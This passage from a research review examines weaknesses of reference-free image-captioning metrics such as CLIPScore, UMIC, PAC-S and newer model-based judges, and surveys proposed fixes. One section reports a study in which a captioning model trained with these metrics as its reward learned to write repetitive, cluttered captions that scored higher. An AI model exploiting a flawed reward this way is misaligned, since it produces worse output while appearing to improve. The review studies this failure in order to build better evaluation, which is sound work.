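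Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, found that CLIP's vectors do record which color belongs to which shape. They used simple computer-generated scenes with two colored shapes and trained linear classifiers to identify the color of a particular shape from CLIP's vectors. On combinations of color and shape not seen in training, the classifiers were right 96% of the time from image vectors and 100% from text vectors, compared with 12% for guessing among the eight colors. Some of that accuracy is possible without knowing the pairing, since vectors from encoders trained only to record which colors were present gave 66% and 85%, respectively.

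Given an image, CLIP chose the correct caption over one with the colors swapped only 56% of the time. Koishigarina and colleagues attributed this to poor alignment. They argued that the image vector and the text vector both encode which color belongs to which object, but in different directions, so the cosine between them barely reflects it. To test this, they left CLIP unchanged and multiplied each text vector by a single matrix trained on captions with swapped attributes. Accuracy on new scenes rose to 95%. In a test on real photographs and captions with swapped parts, the matrix raised the accuracy of the CLIP version used in CLIPScore from 62% to 74%.

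These results count against a strict reading of the impossibility proof. The proof places the vector for two objects exactly at their sum, but its starting condition requires only that an image be closer to the objects it contains than to others. A vector slightly off the sum can meet that condition and still record the pairing. The results also suggest that "weak fine-grained understanding" is an imprecise diagnosis, at least for colors and objects in simple scenes, where much of the loss happens when the vectors are compared. Koishigarina and colleagues did not test counts, times or brands, which make up many of the errors in the ranking test. In more crowded scenes, accuracy from the image vectors fell to about 60%, so some information is missing from the vectors themselves.

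Other information is lost before CLIP compares the image with the text. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave CLIP photographs of one object on, under or beside a piece of furniture, with four possible answers about what each picture showed. The version of CLIP behind CLIPScore chose the correct answer, which named both objects, 62.9% of the time when the smaller object was near the center, but only 31.9% of the time when it was off-center. All 17 models in the study did worse when the smaller object was off-center, by 17.5 to 56 percentage points.

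Chew and colleagues found that the model's vectors for individual image patches still carried information about off-center objects, but that much of it was lost when the model combined them into one vector. Changing how the model weighted the patches in its last layer raised off-center accuracy from 31.9% to 49.2%. Position probably explains only part of the gap in the photographs, though. When the team pasted objects of a fixed, very small size onto plain textures, the same model's accuracy was low everywhere and differed by only 3.4 points between the center and the edge. Ahmadi and Agrawal's size experiment did not control for position, so some of its effect could come from small objects lying further from the center.

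Training may explain this focus on prominent objects. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, pointed out that a caption usually mentions only a few salient things in an image. The image encoder has no access to the caption it will be matched with, so it does best by encoding what captions usually mention. They supported this with experiments that varied how much of an image's content its caption described. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) gives examples of the result, in which CLIP barely responds to a person in a photo dominated by a plane or a bus.

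All of this work concerns CLIP and similar models, so it is relevant to CLIPScore and PAC-S. It does not explain why UMIC, which is built on UNITER, fails just as often in the ranking test.

### From controlled sentences to real captions

Controlled sentences help identify why a score changes. When "giraffe" replaces "brown" and the CLIPScore rises, the replacement explains the rise because nothing else in the caption has changed. But these sentences are poor evidence of how often a weakness affects an evaluation, because a modern captioning system would hardly ever give "giraffe" as a color or scramble a sentence. Real captions do vary in how many objects they name, so a system that lists more objects could gain on CLIPScore for that reason alone. The template sentences do not show how much it would gain once captions also contain actions, relations and mistakes.

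The position of the changed word could also matter. In sentences like "The color of the grass is brown", the answer comes last. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) reports that CLIP's text encoders make less use of later words. In its experiments, putting "This is a photo." in front of a long description one or more times made it harder to match the description to its image. An error early in a caption might therefore change the score more than the same error at the end. The effect is probably smaller in sentences of seven or eight words, and the giraffe example shows that the last word can still change the score a great deal.

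Repeating a test on captions that people wrote can show whether its result holds beyond template sentences. Agarwal and colleagues did this for adjectives. In template sentences, describing an object as "African" gave a CLIPScore about 8 percentage points lower, relative to a neutral caption, than describing it as "American" or "European". In human-written captions that already contained such words, the gap was in the same direction but smaller, at about 5%. Ahmadi and Agrawal did not run a similar check. For the number of objects, a simple check could be to delete one object at a time from COCO captions.

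## Later tests of the metrics and of their replacements

The case for stress-testing a metric has three premises. Ahmadi and Agrawal argued for the first two, and the third follows from how researchers use metrics.

1. Researchers trust a metric when it orders a collection of typical captions much as people do.
2. Most captions in such a collection differ a lot, so a metric can match people's ordering well and still misorder two captions that differ in one detail.
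3. Some uses depend on these close pairs. Strong captioning systems get most things right, so a comparison between them depends on details. When a metric serves as a training reward, training pushes a system toward any flawed caption that scores slightly higher than a good one.

If these premises hold, a metric for such uses needs tests on close alternatives as well as a high correlation with human ratings. The 46% failure rate supports the second premise for CLIPScore, UMIC and PAC-S. Other researchers have since tested the second and third premises.

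### Using a metric as a training reward

In *Cobra Effect in Reference-Free Image Captioning Metrics*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) rewarded a captioning model for high metric scores to see what it would learn to write. They first trained a simple model on COCO captions. The model then wrote two captions for each image, one by always choosing the most probable word and the other by sampling words according to their probabilities. Training made the sampled caption more probable if it scored higher than the first caption and less probable if it scored lower.

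With CLIPScore as the reward, the model's average CLIPScore (times 100) rose from 73.5 to 77.2, but its CIDEr score fell from 110.5 to 52.6. With UMIC as the reward, its CIDEr score fell to 35.0. The captions also became repetitive. Before this training, the model described one photo as "a dog laying on a rug with a tennis ball". After training with CLIPScore, its caption for the same photo ended with "on a rug with a white ball and white ball".

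A fall in CIDEr alone would be weak evidence of worse captions, because CIDEr also penalizes good captions in unusual words. METEOR, which gives more weight to how much of the references a caption covers, hardly changed (27.4 to 27.3 for CLIPScore). This suggests that the captions still named the right things but added clutter. Ma and colleagues also had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, grade the captions. Their results imply that captions from models trained on the existing metrics scored about 14 to 23 points out of 100 below the original model's.

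The experiment supports the third premise, although the flaws it exposed were crude enough for any reader to notice. UMIC's result is the most surprising, because its training had included captions with repeated words, but this evidently did not prepare it for whole repeated phrases.

Ma and colleagues then built a test, Flaws Caption, with five human captions and five flawed ones for each of 5,000 images. A metric succeeds on an image if it gives its highest score to a human caption, so guessing would succeed 50% of the time. UMIC scored 31.3%. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIPScore's underlying model twice, once on human captions alone and once with captions from the reward-trained model as wrong examples.

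| Version of CLIPScore | Kendall's tau, Flickr8K-Expert | Flaws Caption |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.5 | 55.2% |
| Fine-tuned on human captions | 57.4 | 56.3% |
| Fine-tuned with flawed captions as well | 56.3 | 96.6% |

A researcher who chose by correlation would pick the second version, even though it does barely better than guessing on Flaws Caption. The third version's 96.6% on that test is less impressive because it had trained on the kind of flaw the test contains. A model trained with the third version as its reward provides better evidence for the repair, since GPT-4V graded its captions 5.7 points higher than the original model's.

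### Equal correlations, opposite weaknesses

In *ContextRef*, Kreiss, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) compared several metrics with human ratings of the quality of 204 image descriptions, which they took from Wikipedia along with the surrounding article text. They also made ten kinds of change to the descriptions, images or articles, each of which should lower a metric's score. No metric passed all ten checks.

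Some of the metrics compare vectors, as CLIPScore does. Others use the probability that a language model gives to the description, given the image. Almost all of them had a correlation of about 0.4 with the ratings (Pearson's correlation, not Kendall's tau). The table shows, for one metric of each kind, how often a changed description got a lower score, as it should. The CLIP metric is a variant of CLIPScore that also takes the article into account. Frozen combines CLIP with a language model. The last column gives the results after Kreiss and colleagues fine-tuned the CLIP metric on the ratings and the changes together.

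| Change | CLIP | Frozen | CLIP, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of another image | 100% | 66.7% | 100% |
| Shuffled words | 67.6% | 100% | 91.9% |
| Whole description repeated | 65.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Irrelevant sentence added | 80.5% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Wrong colors, clothing or ages | 89.3% | 71.4% | 89.3% |
| Article swapped for another | 43.9% | 58.5% | 48.8% |

Frozen fails on repetition because it averages the log-probability of each word or word piece, and a second copy of a sentence is easy to predict. If the first copy averages −3 and the second −0.5, the whole text averages −1.75, a better score than the original sentence's −3. A correlation of 0.4 does not reveal this failure or the CLIP metric's weakness on word order.

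A metric's failure rate depends heavily on where the wrong captions come from. The CLIP metric scored 89.3% on wrong colors, clothing and ages, but near chance on the VQA pairs. The 89.3% comes from only about 30 descriptions, and GPT-4 picked replacements that were meant to clash with the picture. Ahmadi and Agrawal used another model's actual mistakes, which often name something visible.

Fine-tuning lowered the CLIP metric's correlation with the ratings from 0.36 to 0.30, a drop that could be due to chance in a dataset this small. When Kreiss and colleagues trained on the changes without the ratings, the correlation fell further, to 0.27.

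### Reacting to things that should not matter

A metric can also err in the opposite way, by changing its score when an edit leaves the caption just as good. Tests with wrong captions cannot reveal this fault. Agarwal and colleagues tested for it in CLIPScore, PAC-S, UMIC and two newer metrics by editing simple captions in ways that kept them equally true. Three people compared the two versions in each of 480 pairs. The majority found both acceptable in 97.3% of pairs and had no preference in 96.6%.

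Turning a picture upside down still raised the scores by 6–8%, and rotating it by 10 degrees changed them by 4–6%. Moving the main object from the top left to the bottom right, against the same background, shifted them by 7–9%. A wrong answer had a smaller effect in Ahmadi and Agrawal's ranking test, where it lowered CLIPScore's rescaled average from 0.479 to 0.468. Because CLIPScore is never negative, the average before rescaling fell by at most 0.011/0.479, or 2.3%. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different captions and summary statistics, but it suggests that an object's position can affect CLIPScore more than a false detail does.

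A change that raised every score equally would not affect rankings, so Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how often a harmless change reverses the order of two systems whose average scores differ by 0.7%. For CLIPScore, the order reversed in about 36% of cases when the object moved, 28% when the picture was upside down and 16% when the caption gained a cultural adjective such as "European". The highest rate for any metric was about 37%.

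They presented these figures as a risk to leaderboards, but their formula counts flips on individual images. Averages over a whole test set are steadier, so a leaderboard is probably less likely to change its order. Researchers also normally score competing systems on the same unedited images. Wording may matter more in practice, since one system may habitually use adjectives that lower its scores.

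Agarwal and colleagues proposed a correction that estimates how much harmless changes affect a caption's score and subtracts a multiple of that amount. The correction roughly halved the metrics' sensitivity to such changes. It probably helps little with fine-grained errors, because two nearly identical captions would get nearly identical corrections.

### Judges built on large models

Many newer metrics use a large model that processes the image and the caption together. FLEUR has such a model grade the caption and averages the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities. For example, probabilities of 20% for grade 3, 50% for grade 4 and 30% for grade 5 give an average of 4.1. EXPERT also uses a grade, but from a model that its developers fine-tuned for scoring. VQAScore is the probability that a model answers "Yes" when asked whether the picture shows what the caption describes.

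These judges take a lot of computation to run. *BEiTScore* (Gomes, Martins and Zerva, 2026) introduces a metric 20 to 60 times smaller and compares it with the judges and with older metrics on two sets of hard pairs, SugarCrepe and Winoground. In SugarCrepe, the wrong captions are fluent sentences that add, replace or swap an object, attribute or relation. Each Winoground item has two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different order. The Winoground group score counts an item as correct only if the metric picks the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption.

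| Metric | SugarCrepe | Winoground group score |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| CLIPScore | 77.1 | 8.5 |
| PAC-S | 77.2 | 6.8 |
| FLEUR | 88.0 | 28.8 |
| EXPERT | 89.7 | 28.3 |
| BEiTScore (large version) | 88.7 | 34.5 |
| VQAScore | 92.0 | 44.8 |
| People | 98.9 | 85.5 |

The newer metrics are clearly better at this than CLIPScore and PAC-S, but still well behind people on Winoground. CLIPScore's overall 77.1 also covers a wide range of results, from 93.6% when the wrong caption replaces an object to 61.2% when it swaps two objects. The high score on replaced objects fits its good results on FOIL, where every error is of that kind.

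CLIPScore's group score is below chance. Each item has four scores, one for each combination of image and caption, and the metric succeeds only if the two correct combinations score highest. With random scores, this happens one time in six (16.7%). If each score were just the sum of a number for the image and a number for the caption, the metric would never succeed, because the two correct combinations would have the same total as the two wrong ones. CLIPScore's result is what one would expect if its scores on these items depend mostly on the image and the caption separately, and little on whether they match.

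VQAScore provides some of the clearest support for the second premise. It has the best results on both sets of hard pairs, but its tau on Flickr8K-Expert is only 41.0, compared with 52.3 for CLIPScore in the same study. On five other sets of ratings, the two metrics are within two points of each other. Someone choosing a metric by these correlations would have little reason to pick VQAScore.

Gomes and colleagues also tested the premise within a single metric, BEiTScore. They trained it first on hard negatives, most of them fluent false captions written by a language model, and then on human ratings. Leaving out the first stage changed the large version's correlation with human ratings by at most 2.4 points across six datasets. But on nocaps-FOIL, a FOIL-style test with a wider range of objects, training on the hard negatives raised average precision from 72.5 to 87.3.

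Average precision depends on how well the scores separate correct from incorrect captions across all images. The share of pairs in which the correct caption scored higher rose only from 95.8% to 98.2%, so most of the benefit was in comparing captions of different images. Harder pairs improved more. The Winoground group score went from 27.0 to 34.5, and accuracy averaged over SugarCrepe's seven kinds of error went from 83.3% to 88.7%. (The paper prints 88.3% for the first of these averages, but its seven separate results average 83.3%.)

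Another limit of CLIP is that its text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words). Gomes and colleagues made pairs of long descriptions that differ only after that point. CLIPScore and PAC-S got none of them right, since the encoder receives the same text for both descriptions in a pair. EXPERT got 94.3% right and the large version of BEiTScore got 90.7%.

The judges also have weaknesses. For *RIGEL*, Koyama, Matsuda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small multimodal model on human ratings and gave it a new output layer that covers only the five possible grades. RIGEL picks the true caption in 98.7% of FOIL pairs. But it gave 0.78 to a caption that had "cremes" for "crepes" on a sign and left out the background, while people gave that caption 0.42. FLEUR and the GPT-4o-based judge G-VEval both gave it 0.83.

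Koyama and colleagues chose this example to illustrate a failure, so it does not show how often such failures happen. Gomes and colleagues tested pairs in which one caption misreports text in the image. FLEUR scored the correct caption higher in 87.9% of the pairs, and VQAScore did so in 93.3%. A judge can give a misreading too high a grade and still rank the correct caption above it.

Irrelevant changes also shift the scores of judges built on large models. Agarwal and colleagues included FLEUR and a judge based on GPT-5 in their audit, and the scores of both moved in the same directions as CLIPScore, though by less. The judges in the table above use older models (FLEUR's dates from 2023), so current models could do better than those results.

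Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CapProbe*, objected to asking a model to grade captions, because such judges tend to favor long or fluent text whether or not it is accurate. Instead, they have a language model see only the caption and answer multiple-choice questions about the image, with "uncertain" as an option. A wrong answer suggests an error in the caption, while "uncertain" suggests an omission. With about 74 questions per image, the benchmark can show which details a caption gets wrong. However, someone must prepare and check the questions for each image in advance, which gives up the main convenience of a reference-free metric.

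Researchers still make little use of close alternatives when they validate metrics. The main comparison in *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025) uses five sets of human ratings, as well as Pascal-50S and FOIL. Koyama and colleagues also used ratings and FOIL for image captions. Neither they, Gomes and colleagues, nor Agarwal and colleagues used Ahmadi and Agrawal's public dataset, so their results do not show how much the newer metrics would reduce the 46% failure rate.

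### The remedies that Ahmadi and Agrawal proposed

Ahmadi and Agrawal suggested, but did not test, two ways to improve the underlying models: training with hard negatives and using object-centric representations, which give each object its own vector. UMIC already had a version of both, since it was trained on corrupted captions and receives each detected object as a separate input, yet it failed as often as the other two metrics. If the remedies work, their success must therefore depend on how they are implemented.

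Agrawal worked on the first remedy with other colleagues at Mila. In *Contrasting Intra-Modal and Ranking Cross-Modal Hard Negatives*, Zhang, Awal and Agrawal (2023) created up to four wrong versions of each COCO caption. One swapped two nouns. In the others, a language model replaced an adjective, a verb or a noun, for example turning a wooden chair into a plastic one. They then fine-tuned CLIP with two added penalties. The first pushes the text vectors of the true and wrong captions apart. The second, like the penalty used to train UMIC, applies until the true caption's score exceeds the wrong one's by a required margin. UMIC's required margin was fixed, but Zhang and colleagues set theirs at each step to the average margin in the previous step, up to a limit, so it grows as the model improves.

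The model's accuracy rose by 12.1 percentage points on SugarCrepe and by 23.7 on the part of ARO that tests relations, but its image classification accuracy fell by 1.6 points. The ARO gain is weaker evidence because that test also swaps nouns, and the model had trained on such swaps. With more training data, the model reached 87.5% on SugarCrepe, close to the judges' accuracy, while keeping CLIP's two separate encoders. These benchmarks do not show whether CLIPScore would still agree with human ratings if the model replaced CLIP in it.

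A metric may rank two captions correctly without using the image if one reads better than the other. This limits tests that use hard negatives in text, including Ahmadi and Agrawal's own pairs. *VisMin* (Awal, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem by also varying the image. A language model proposed a small edit to a caption, such as changing a dog to a doll, and an image generator altered the picture to match. When the task is to match one caption to one of two pictures, the caption's wording alone does not indicate which picture is correct.

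Each of the 2,084 test items in VisMin changes only an object, an attribute, a count or a spatial relation. At least four of five people had to approve an item at each of four checks. Only 26% of the generated images passed the first check, and the others failed mainly because they looked unnatural. The models that Awal and colleagues tested did fairly well on objects and attributes, had trouble with counting and scored below chance on spatial relations. Fine-tuning CLIP on 64,392 similar examples, which had passed only automatic filters, improved its results on various other benchmarks and made it better at matching ordinary COCO images with their captions.

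Agrawal also worked on object-centric representations. *CTRL-O* (2025) describes a model that represents objects in separate "slots", which a user can direct with language. Its experiments covered locating objects, generating images and answering questions about images. They do not show whether a captioning metric built on such slots would make fewer fine-grained errors.
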